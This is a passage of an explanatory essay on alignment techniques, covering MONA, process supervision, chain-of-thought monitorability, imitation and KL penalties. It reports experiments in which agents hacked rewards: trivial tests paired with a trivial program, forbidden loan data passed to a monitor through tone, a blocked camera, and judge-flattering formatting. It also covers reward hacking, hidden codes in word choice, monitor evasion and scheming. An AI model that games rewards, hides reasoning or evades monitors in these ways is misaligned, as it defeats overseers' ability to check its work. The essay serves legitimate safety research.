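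Ordinary training produced higher measured reward but much worse programs. When asked for a program to remove consecutive duplicates from a list, one agent wrote tests that used only an empty list, then a program that always returned an empty list. Agents of both kinds tried this cheat during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

The experiment is less like real software work than it sounds. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. It is also unclear why MONA worked. Tests that use only an empty list can be valid and correct, so a marker who checked only for validity and correctness would give them full marks, and MONA training would not discourage them.

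When Filan pressed him on this, Lindner said the marking model had probably favoured fuller tests without being asked to, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He considered the setup realistic because a human overseer would also find it odd to see the same test over and over. That seems fair, but it means the protection depended heavily on the overseer's slight preference for honest work. If the marks in the worked example were both 8, MONA would offer no protection beyond the trained model's own habits.

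Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in a loan-application experiment, using five seeds for each method. Ordinary training taught Gemini to get forbidden information past a monitor and make nearly perfect decisions. MONA reached about 70% accuracy, roughly the best possible without that information.

The remaining setting, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. If the honest solution takes 6 moves, it earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, and if the cheat takes 20 moves, it earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. Training on the total reward for the game therefore favours the cheat.

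The researchers built an expert agent that pushes in only one box, and based the approval for each action on the expert's expected reward from that point on. Because the expert would never push in a second box, blocking the camera doesn't raise its expected reward and so earns no approval. With accurate approval, MONA agents learned the honest solution.

### Longer horizons and noisy approval

The grid game is small enough for the researchers to vary the horizon, the number of steps over which an action earns credit. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50, which covers the whole game, is ordinary reinforcement learning. At horizons in between, an action gets credit for the next few rewards plus the overseer's approval of the resulting situation. As the horizon grew, the agents began to block the camera, at first from starting positions where the cheat took few steps and eventually from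 nearly all of them.

The researchers also added random errors to the approval, to imitate an overseer who often misjudges. This made agents with very short horizons incompetent, but a somewhat longer horizon could compensate. Lindner told Filan that agents still behaved well under this noise with horizons of something like 5 to 15 steps, while shorter horizons led them to fail at the task and longer ones led them to cheat. As the approval gets worse, the shortest workable horizon gets longer, because the agent has to look further ahead to make up for bad advice. The longest safe horizon stays the same, because the cheat still takes the same number of steps.

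Lindner was surprised by how little the noise hurt, but he acknowledged that random noise is a fairly harmless kind of error because it is unlikely to favour a cheat repeatedly. An overseer who consistently overrates the first steps of a cheat would be more dangerous, and these experiments did not include one.

When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could have longer horizons without cheating. This suggests that making cheats longer and harder to set up could recover some of the lost ability. On a real task, however, nobody knows how long the shortest cheat is, so developers would have to guess cautiously.

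The researchers also repeated the game with neural networks, which are closer to real AI systems than the exact calculation in the main version. In two of three ordinary training runs, the agent learned to block the camera. The researchers then started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the cheat. This shows that MONA can change what training reinforces even when the agent already knows how to cheat.

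Even so, a longer horizon doesn't always make an agent more capable. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, the first with rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and the second with −1, +10 and −100. With a horizon of one step and no approval, the agent compares +1 with −1 and takes the first path, for a total of 91. With a horizon of two steps, it compares −9 with +9 and takes the second path, for a total of −91. Because of cases like this, Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove a general rule about how the horizon affects the trade-off between safety and performance. Lindner said they never found a set of assumptions they were happy with.

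### Approval that depends on results

The approval has to reflect how good the plan looks in advance, without checking what it leads to. In the loan setting, basing approval on results brought the cheating back, even though results are usually better evidence than forecasts. The researchers took the agent's work after its first step, let a frozen copy of the model finish the task, and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to convey the forbidden information through the tone of its writing, and the frozen copy responded to the tone.

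Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer scores an action | What follows |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well the overseer could finish the task after it | Very safe, but rewards only steps that would help the overseer |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | Rewards plans that the overseer understands but could not carry out |
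| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a high reward without revealing that it comes from a cheat |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the reward | The agent can gain by nudging the overseer into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Close to ordinary training, apart from cheats that the simulation can't reproduce |
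| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | The same as ordinary training |

They expect it will often be right to predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, and they used this approach in their main experiments. The prediction market is a harder case because people betting on an AI's success might notice that it is about to cheat and bet on a high reward. The overseer would then see a promising forecast and unknowingly approve the cheat.

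According to Filan, MONA works if the overseer doesn't foresee the high reward, or foresees both the reward and the cheating behind it. It fails if the overseer foresees the reward but not the cheating. Lindner thought this was unlikely when a person simply thinks a plan through. Filan's counterexample was an AI that sets up something to pursue a goal by itself, such as a company or another program. The overseer can be confident that the new system will hit its target without knowing how. Lindner agreed that approving such a step makes the reward depend on the outcome again. There are many chances to make this mistake in alignment research, because training another model is an ordinary step.

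### Learned approval

People can't score every step of a large training run, so in practice a model would have to learn to give the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this on the grid game. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data the MONA team had released for the neural-network version, without rerunning the experiment. Ordinary training ended with cheating in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA with ideal approval ended with no cheating and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

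Heath then trained two simple models on examples of play, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it would lead to cheating. The approval was the first prediction minus the second, so an action with a predicted 60% chance of leading to the intended behaviour and a 10% chance of leading to cheating would score 0.5. The best agent trained on this approval never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of games.

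The apparent trade-off between safety and performance is very large, but may be mostly due to a lack of training. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. More training might have produced a competent agent that didn't cheat, or it might have brought the cheating back. The experiment does show that not cheating is weak evidence of safety unless the agent can also do the task.

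### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote programs that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. Flattery is another single-step cheat, since an answer that pleases the overseer earns approval immediately.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step cheats are easier to catch and usually less harmful than multi-step ones, because one step gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with its overseers and starts from a situation that people still understand. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the step. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a weak model that might be hours of work, but a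 much more capable model could do serious damage in minutes. The safe step therefore shrinks as the model improves, and the overseer has to judge smaller fragments of a plan.

Approval can also reward a bad long-term plan. Filan raised an objection from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticized myopic training in 2020. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines that the book will sell well, without realizing that it will sell as propaganda. The overseer approves the paragraph, and training has rewarded the start of a harmful plan. Lindner accepted that such behaviour could score as well as anything else under MONA. He replied that training is much less likely to find it, because each small move towards it would have to look better to the overseer than honest work.

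A model can also have aims that its developers did not intend. It may have picked them up in pretraining, from text written by people who make long plans, or it may have learned a goal that was only correlated with the reward during training. Such a model might think about its own situation and take a step now that commits its later self to those aims. MONA doesn't reward this, but it doesn't prevent it either, so it is not a defence against scheming by a model that already has such aims. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern, though they don't think it is bound to happen.

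Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, explained in the discussion of the post that he and his colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because there was not yet much serious reward hacking to prevent. The paper recommends better monitoring first, but warns that using a monitor's verdict as part of the reward in ordinary training teaches the agent to evade the monitor. It compares this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. For instance, an agent that makes money by sending out malicious code might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would learn this only if compressing the code looked useful to the overseer in its own right.

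The balance may have shifted since then. In Epoch AI's 2026 test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs to try for a lucky score. An overseer who rated each step could refuse to approve the fifth such run, and MONA would not reward the agent for starting a run that later produced a lucky score. This prediction is based on how the method works and still needs to be tested.

### How capable a MONA agent could become

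Lindner told Filan that MONA might produce systems well beyond human level, good enough to automate alignment research without many of the risks, though he didn't claim it could match the best possible result of ordinary reinforcement learning. His main reason was that judging a proposal is easier than coming up with one. He often recognizes at once that a student's research proposal is worth doing, even though he would never have thought of it himself. An agent trained on his approval could therefore become a much better researcher than he is, and one trained on the approval of better researchers could become better still.

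He also said it was very hard to know. Leike relies on the same difference between judging and inventing, but judging is harder under MONA. A reviewer of a finished paper can look at the results, while a MONA overseer has to decide whether an experiment is worth running before anyone has run it. Judging in advance is hardest in conceptual work, where an agent trained on experts' approval would learn to propose what they find promising, including ideas they are all wrong about.

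Some mistakes by the overseer are easy to repair. In the discussion of the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah imagined an agent that is booking a restaurant table and clicks on the menu because an inattentive overseer approved the click. At the next step, the overseer can see what happened and approve going back, so the agent is slightly inefficient but still useful. Research should allow many such corrections, since a researcher can abandon a failed experiment and try another. Mistakes are harder to repair when an approach looks bad for months before it works, because the overseer would have to keep approving steps that show no progress.

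A reader of the post asked whether the overseer might as well choose the actions itself. Shah replied that the agents' true performance rose during training in both language-model experiments, so they ended up better than the model they started from, which was also their overseer. This is some evidence that an agent can come to outperform its overseer. The evidence is weaker than it looks because, in the coding experiment, only the agent had instructions to perform badly, and part of the feedback came from running the programs and checking the loan decisions.

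MONA may also reduce the compute needed for training a little, since training doesn't have to carry credit back through long sequences, and Lindner said that rewarding good early steps can help an agent explore more efficiently. But he expected the approval to take more resources than this saves. Much of the burden would be what Leike calls a development tax, in the form of time from people who are good enough to judge research. Those people are scarce in alignment, and the agent is supposed to multiply their work.

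The experiments don't show how much performance this kind of training would sacrifice on a real research project. The language-model tasks had two steps each, and the longer task was a game on a grid. The team had tried more realistic settings, but at the time it was hard to get any reinforcement learning to work on language models over many steps. Shah wrote that the core team had moved on to other things and hoped others would take up the work. In June 2025, Lindner said that realistic demonstrations were the follow-up he most wanted to see, and that they should now be much easier to run because agents had improved.

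## What is lost when an AI must stay understandable

MONA is one way to restrict an AI to plans and reasoning that people can follow. This restriction makes mistakes and bad aims easier to notice, but it also rules out good solutions that nobody can explain. The loss of ability depends on how many of the best solutions it rules out.

### Supervising the process

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, argues for process supervision. Ought is the research organisation that developed Elicit, an AI research assistant. Under process supervision, developers divide a task into pieces that people understand and train each piece to do its own job well. Under outcome supervision, they adjust all the parts of a system together to improve the final result.

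Developers who supervise outcomes would train an AI that advises a company on which past decisions made money. Developers who supervise the process would have people examine each proposed decision beforehand, using AI tools, and train the system to propose what those people endorse. A compromise would use profit forecasts only to choose among options that look equally good. People already trust many things because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes do it.

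Ought lists alignment research, policy and long-range forecasting among the tasks that most need process supervision. Outcome data in these fields is expensive or impossible to collect, because it can take decades to find out whether advice was right. Process supervision also gives the system no outcome measure to game.

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on a single measure will almost always produce a better score on that measure. In image recognition and language processing, networks trained as a whole have far outperformed systems with separately designed parts. Training this way also changes what the parts do. A component built to summarize documents might start passing on whatever helps the next component score well, whether or not it is a good summary.

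Process supervision sacrifices the least performance where there is no outcome to train on, because developers have no score to give up. Much of alignment research has no such outcome, but some does. Chen and colleagues set agents to repair faulty models, and the agents beat the human ideas by improving a score.

### Endgame tables and the three-way trade-off

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Ideally, a model would outperform any person, and its chain of thought would be both faithful, meaning that it records the reasoning that really produced the answer, and readable by people. The argument against confining AI to understandable reasoning is that above human level, developers can have only two of these three properties.

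| What developers keep | What they give up | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and readable reasoning | Superhuman ability | A system that reasons much as a person might, with its mistakes in view |
| Superhuman ability and faithful reasoning | Readability | An accurate record that people can't follow |
| Superhuman ability and readable reasoning | Faithfulness | A simplified or misleading account of how the system got its answer |

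Chess endgame tables illustrate the problem. A table gives the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position.

The table is never wrong, but many of its moves have no short explanation. A grandmaster might say that a king move "gains time", but the same remark would fit moves that give up the win. A full explanation would have to show that the move wins against every defence. If the losing side has three replies at each of 40 turns, there are 3⁴⁰ lines of play, or about 12 billion billion. A computer can store the answer because many of these lines pass through the same positions, but no person could follow the full explanation.

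This extreme case shows only that some correct answers have no short explanation. The usual proof of Pythagoras' theorem, by contrast, covers infinitely many triangles in a few lines.

Training can also make readable reasoning less faithful. If training rewards short, correct answers to questions that need long calculations, a model could learn to store intermediate results in its choice of words. Choosing between two equally natural words at each of 25 points in a text can distinguish more than 33 million cases, and the text still looks normal. Developers could test for such a code by having another model paraphrase the reasoning halfway through. If accuracy then fell sharply, the exact wording was probably carrying information.

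### Settling for human level

One reply is to accept the trade-off and give up superhuman ability. People may want that ability eventually, but much safety research doesn't require it, so a human-level system with faithful, readable reasoning might be enough for now. This reply depends on the first premise of the case for a workable range, that useful alignment research doesn't require a superintelligence.

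The way language models work gives some reason to think such a system would be safer. A model produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment passes through a fixed number of layers. With 100 layers, a calculation can have at most about 100 successive stages before the model has to write something. Over 1,000 fragments it can have up to 100,000 stages, but only if the model repeatedly passes intermediate results through the text. If planning an elaborate deception takes several thousand stages, the model can't do it without writing part of the plan where people can see it. There may therefore be a period when models can do good alignment research in writing but are too weak to plan a deception without writing.

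This argument is most convincing for a model that has only learned to predict human text, because people rarely write in hidden codes. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for developing one. A later model trained on the first model's output could then learn the code too, even if its own developers never rewarded its use.

### Byrnes on where the ability comes from

A system that is never trained on real-world results must get its ability from somewhere else. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, examines this problem in a proposal, later known as MONA, by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. Ought's version of process-based supervision tries to keep each piece of hidden thinking small, whereas Karnofsky's would let an AI think for hours in a way nobody can read, provided that it is cut off from the world while it thinks and the overseer judges its next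 step before anyone carries it out. Byrnes objects that "process" is misleading here, because each written step is itself the outcome of hidden thinking.

Such a system can draw on what it learned in pretraining, on its thinking within each step, and on the overseer's judgement. Byrnes expects the overseer's judgement to limit what the system can do. The AI has no stake in the project and proposes whatever will look best to someone who hasn't been doing the work. The overseer must therefore pick out the useful step from a huge number of similar ones, which is much harder than agreeing with a good suggestion from a colleague who wants the project to succeed.

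An overseer's marks become less reliable when an AI searches many proposals for the one with the highest mark. As a hypothetical example, suppose the one useful proposal gets a mark of 8, while the marks of useless ones average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The useful proposal outscores a single useless one 99.9% of the time, but if the AI searches through 999 useless ones, the chance that at least one outscores it is 74%. If the overseer studies the project closely enough to cut the standard deviation to 0.6, that chance falls to about 0.03%. Careful overseers can solve the problem, but they may have to repeat much of the work.

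Lindner argues that an agent can outgrow its overseer because recognizing a good proposal is easier than inventing one. His argument is weaker because the good proposals he recognizes come from students who are trying to do good research, and he doesn't have to compare each proposal with the most appealing of a thousand bad ones.

Byrnes expects the worst losses among steps that are valuable for what they might reveal. For example, an AI might ask to reread the logs of last month's training run because a number in them now seems odd. This could be the best move available, but an overseer who hasn't seen the number has no reason to prefer it to rereading any other log. Like Farquhar and colleagues, he expects the method to miss moves such as AlphaGo's Move 37, and he doubts that more thorough, AI-assisted checks would entirely prevent this.

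He thinks that requiring an AI to stay understandable would greatly reduce the overall performance of any system powerful enough to transform the world, possibly so much that the system would achieve nothing important. For the AI of 2023, he thought the requirement might not reduce performance at all, or might even improve it.

He also doesn't think this makes the AI much safer. He agrees that the method stops training from gradually reinforcing harmful actions in the world. But an AI that thinks well enough to earn approval has to plan ahead, invent strategies and notice what it doesn't know, and it would need the same skills to carry out a dangerous plan. He doubts the system could still do much if developers limited its hidden thinking enough to remove the danger. This is similar to Bostrom's dilemma about stunting, but applies to a single step of thought.

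Byrnes assumes that powerful AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, roughly as a brain does, and he warns that his conclusions might not apply to language models. He also worries that his objections have good answers he didn't find. Language models get much of their ability from human text before they are trained on outcomes, so they have more to draw on than the systems he has in mind. His point about the overseer's missing context applies equally to them.

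### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The trade-off is less severe if people can learn what the machine has learned. Chess is a good test because AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became much stronger than any person by playing against itself, without training on human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found that many of its internal patterns correspond closely to human chess concepts.

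The match with human concepts may be weaker in the parts of a network that matter most. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that drive its best play.

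Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. When it chooses a move, AlphaZero compares possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and some that it rejected, and recorded the network's internal activity at each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. They then looked for another list, *v*, with as few large entries as possible, such that

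v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the condition holds, *v* picks out something that is more present in the plan AlphaZero chose, and Schut and colleagues treat it as a candidate concept.

The researchers kept only candidate concepts that another player could learn. To test this, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions involving the concept. They had it study some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining concept was novel, meaning that AlphaZero's games explained it better than human games did. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

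The grandmasters saw a small selection of the candidates, chosen for being teachable. The other 98% were not necessarily impossible for people to learn, since many were probably familiar ideas or fitted only a single position.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

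| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The chess players' combined score on the puzzles rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. In one puzzle, most players would keep attacking the black king, but AlphaZero slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. In another, it gives up its queen for a long-term advantage.

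The study is small, and Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, and the study had no comparison group to rule this out. Still, some of the best players in the world seem to have learned something from a machine in a short time. If overseers of AI research could do the same, they could approve plans they would once have rejected.

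Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to chess puzzles still missed more than half of the puzzles afterwards, and Schut and colleagues found it hard to put the underlying concepts into words. AlphaZero had acquired these concepts by training on the outcomes of games. If its developers had rewarded only moves that grandmasters approved in advance, it might never have found the ideas that they later learned from it. Chess players had good reason to trust AlphaZero's strange moves because it wins, but a strange idea about how to align a superintelligence has no such record to support it.

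### Measuring the cost

Researchers have begun to measure what is lost by keeping current language models' reasoning readable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict features of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. Across 24 test environments, reading the chain of thought was usually far more effective than looking only at actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

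OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred, then gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and coding. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could reach similar ability to a large model that reasoned only briefly, and was easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger network can do more of its reasoning internally, before it writes anything.

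The smaller model needs more computing power to produce its answer, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. As an invented example, suppose the large model scores 70% after brief reasoning, and the smaller one needs three times as much computing power to match it. With that much power, the large model might score 73%, so developers who chose the smaller model would give up three points to get reasoning that a monitor can use.

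This loss is modest for alignment research, but only where a smaller model can catch up with a larger one. If the largest model already reasons for as long as is useful, smaller models may be unable to match it. OpenAI trained each model only once, did not count the extra waiting time, and measured ability on problems similar to those in training. Monitoring also worked badly in at least one environment, which tested whether models reveal that they are flattering the user.

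These models gained part of their ability from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Over two of OpenAI's large training runs, this training didn't noticeably reduce monitorability. Developers can therefore keep reasoning readable without supervising every step, at least for now. They may instead need to avoid training the reasoning itself, and OpenAI has since written that it tries to avoid strong training pressure directly on chains of thought.

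Long reasoning is expensive, and the commercial pressure to shorten it can make it less readable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to reason more briefly. Another model scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 by how completely it covered the reasoning and how easily a person could understand it. On a set of difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

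They then tried to repair the damage. For each question, the model produced several chains of thought, each with an answer. Training rewarded a chain if its own answer was more likely after it than after the others:

reward = ln(probability of the answer after this chain) − ln(average probability after all the chains)

Suppose an answer one fragment long has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 after three others. The average of the four is 0.4, so the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.4, or about 0.69. If the probability is 0.4 after every chain, the chain doesn't help a reader predict the answer, and the reward is zero. A penalty for changing which answers follow a given chain discourages the model from inventing a private code.

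Training for readability recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions, while the model kept 80% of the reduction in reasoning length. On a mathematics competition, where the model had not been trained for readability, it recovered 24% and kept 73% of the reduction. Performance on the mathematics and on a general knowledge test held steady or improved, so the main drawback in this case was longer reasoning.

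The measured loss is small so far. But the tests mostly use problems that experts can already solve and explain, and the three-way trade-off is predicted to become severe only beyond that level. The score that Anwar and colleagues used for these results also depends on whether the reasoning looks complete and clear, and a false explanation can look that way too. In other tests, however, they found that the gains from their method came with more faithful reasoning.

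### Which alignment work needs an explanation

In some alignment research, most of what people want is an explanation they can follow, so little is lost by requiring one. The theorem about MONA's incentives is useful because a reader can see why it holds and which assumptions it needs. People also need to follow the reasoning behind a safety test, to judge whether it measures the right thing, and behind an argument that a new system is safe to use.

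For some tasks, a good answer may have no simple explanation. The best way to remove a fault from a model might depend on thousands of small choices about data and settings, with no short reason why they work together. An input that makes a model misbehave might look like random characters. Requiring an explanation could rule out the best answers to such tasks, and people often don't need one because they can run the input or test the repaired model. A readable record of how the AI found the answer is still useful, since it may reveal problems that the tests miss.

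A computer-checked proof may be far too long to read, but a program can confirm every step, so people only have to understand the statement being proved. This could allow very opaque systems to do useful mathematical work on safety. People would still need to choose the right statement, and nobody knows how to express "this model will not deceive us" in a form that a program can check.

The loss is greatest when an answer can be neither explained briefly nor tested safely. For example, an AI might examine the billions of numbers inside a more capable system and conclude, from a million faint clues, that the system isn't scheming. A chess player who doubts an endgame table can play the move and see what happens, but developers can't safely test this verdict that way. An AI limited to explainable reasoning would sometimes be unable to reach a verdict, and developers would have to wait or take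 the risk without its help.

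## Keeping an AI close to human behaviour

Developers who can't follow an AI's reasoning might still trust it if it behaves like people they trust. They could train it only to imitate those people. They could let it improve on imitation but use a KL penalty to keep it close to what people would do. Or they could use a quantilizer, which picks at random among the best of the actions those people might have taken. All these methods limit how far the AI can depart from human behaviour, and so perhaps how much better than people it can become.

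### Pure imitation

If a careful researcher would almost never sabotage an experiment, neither would a faithful imitation of that researcher. Imitation learning also gives a system no reward for results, so there is no reward to hack. But it keeps the system's ability near human level, because training penalizes any difference from what the researcher would have done, including proposing a better experiment.

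An imitator can still do somewhat better than the people it copies. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on records of human chess games, and it sometimes outplayed everyone in the records. It did so when it nearly always chose the move it rated most likely, instead of varying its moves as people do. Similarly, if 60% of researchers make the right choice on each of a set of decisions, and the rest make various mistakes, a system that always copies the most common choice will be right every time. But if most of the researchers make the same mistake, the system will copy it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that an imitator can draw on specialists in many fields and combine facts that no single person has combined. Its framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, which alignment research may well need.

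Imitators can also work faster than people and in large numbers. If 1,000 copies of an imitator each worked at ten times human speed, they would do 10,000 researcher-years of work in a year. Together they could be superhuman, and possibly dangerous for that reason, even if none of them had an idea that a human expert couldn't have. The essay *when to use quantilization* describes this as superintelligence of speed rather than quality.

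It is less clear that such a group could make progress by thinking for a long time. A person who works on a problem for a year learns a lot, but current language models mostly reproduce what people already know, and they usually can't update their own parameters as they work. The 10,000 researcher-years might therefore amount to the same few weeks of thought, repeated many times. A good enough imitation of a person might in principle include learning, since people learn, but it would have to stay faithful over months of new discoveries. Developers could instead add a way for the system to learn from its results, but then it would no longer be a pure imitator, and the original reason for trusting it would no longer apply.

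Small errors also accumulate. An imitator with a 1% chance each hour of doing something that no researcher would do has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 200 hours. After that, it may be in a situation that its training data doesn't cover.

### The KL penalty

Developers who want more than imitation can start with an imitator and train it further with rewards. To keep it from changing too much, they often add a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximize

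expected reward − β × KL(new ‖ reference)

The reference is the system before this training. The KL divergence, KL(new ‖ reference), is the average of

ln(new probability ÷ reference probability)

over the answers that the new system gives. It is zero if the two systems give every answer equally often. If the new system always gives an answer that the reference gives one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, called nats. If the new system ever gives an answer that the reference would never give, the divergence is infinite.

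The weight β (beta) is the price of one nat, measured in reward. The best possible system under this objective has a simple form, which appears in *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7. With a large β, the system stays close to the reference. With a small β, it favours the answer with the highest reward, even if the reference rarely gives that answer. Choosing β therefore means deciding how much to trust the reward compared with the reference.

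*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a system with three possible answers. The reference gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and a bad one that exploits a flaw in the reward 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose that the flawed reward scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula then gives these results:

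| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 53% | 44% | 2% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.03 | 47% | 0.1% | 53% | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.40 |

As β falls, good answers at first replace mediocre ones, but then the bad answer replaces the good ones. The average reward rises all the way down the table, so developers who looked only at the reward would see steady improvement.

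### When more optimization makes the answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in real language models. A reward model is a network that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers treated a large reward model's outputs as the ground truth and used them to train smaller reward models. They then optimized language models against the smaller ones, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

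With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the formula

true score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula after trying up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at 1 when the system keeps the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of 22,000 gives a score of 0.75, about the same as keeping the best of six.

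Better reward models led to higher peak performance, but a KL penalty didn't measurably raise the peak. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. In their experiments, at least, it limited the damage from a poor reward model but didn't make up for the model's errors.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, true quality in best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. The paper also presents an algorithm to find the best n, but the algorithm needs examples whose true quality is known, and these are scarce in much of alignment research.

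*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general mathematical argument that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if the agent's capability is limited enough, even a reward with little information can let it do better than people do today. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". This supports the idea of a workable range, but it doesn't establish that the range extends far enough for alignment research.

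### What the penalty costs

Developers have recently begun to drop the KL penalty when a simple rule can check the answers, since it slows training and may not improve performance. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the options on school mathematics problems. In some runs an exact rule checked the answers, and in others a language model judged them. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 37.5% of the problems before training, reached these scores afterwards:

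| Training method | Rule checks the answers | Language model judges the answers |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered this model's score by half a point when the reward was reliable, although it lowered an even smaller model's score by about eight points. The penalty made a difference of more than 50 points when the reward came from a judge that the model could exploit. Without it, models learned to get high ratings from the judge by adding stray brackets and formatting tags.

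Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in every column, without keeping the model close to the reference. It steers training away from solutions where a slight change in the model would sharply change the reward, because Ackermann and colleagues found that reward hacking often has this feature. If the method works as well on much larger models, staying close to human behaviour won't be the best protection against ordinary reward hacking, though it might still protect against harms that nobody thought to include in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail if the reward is wrong across a whole range of similar answers.

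### Rare errors with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is tiny. Their result applies when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

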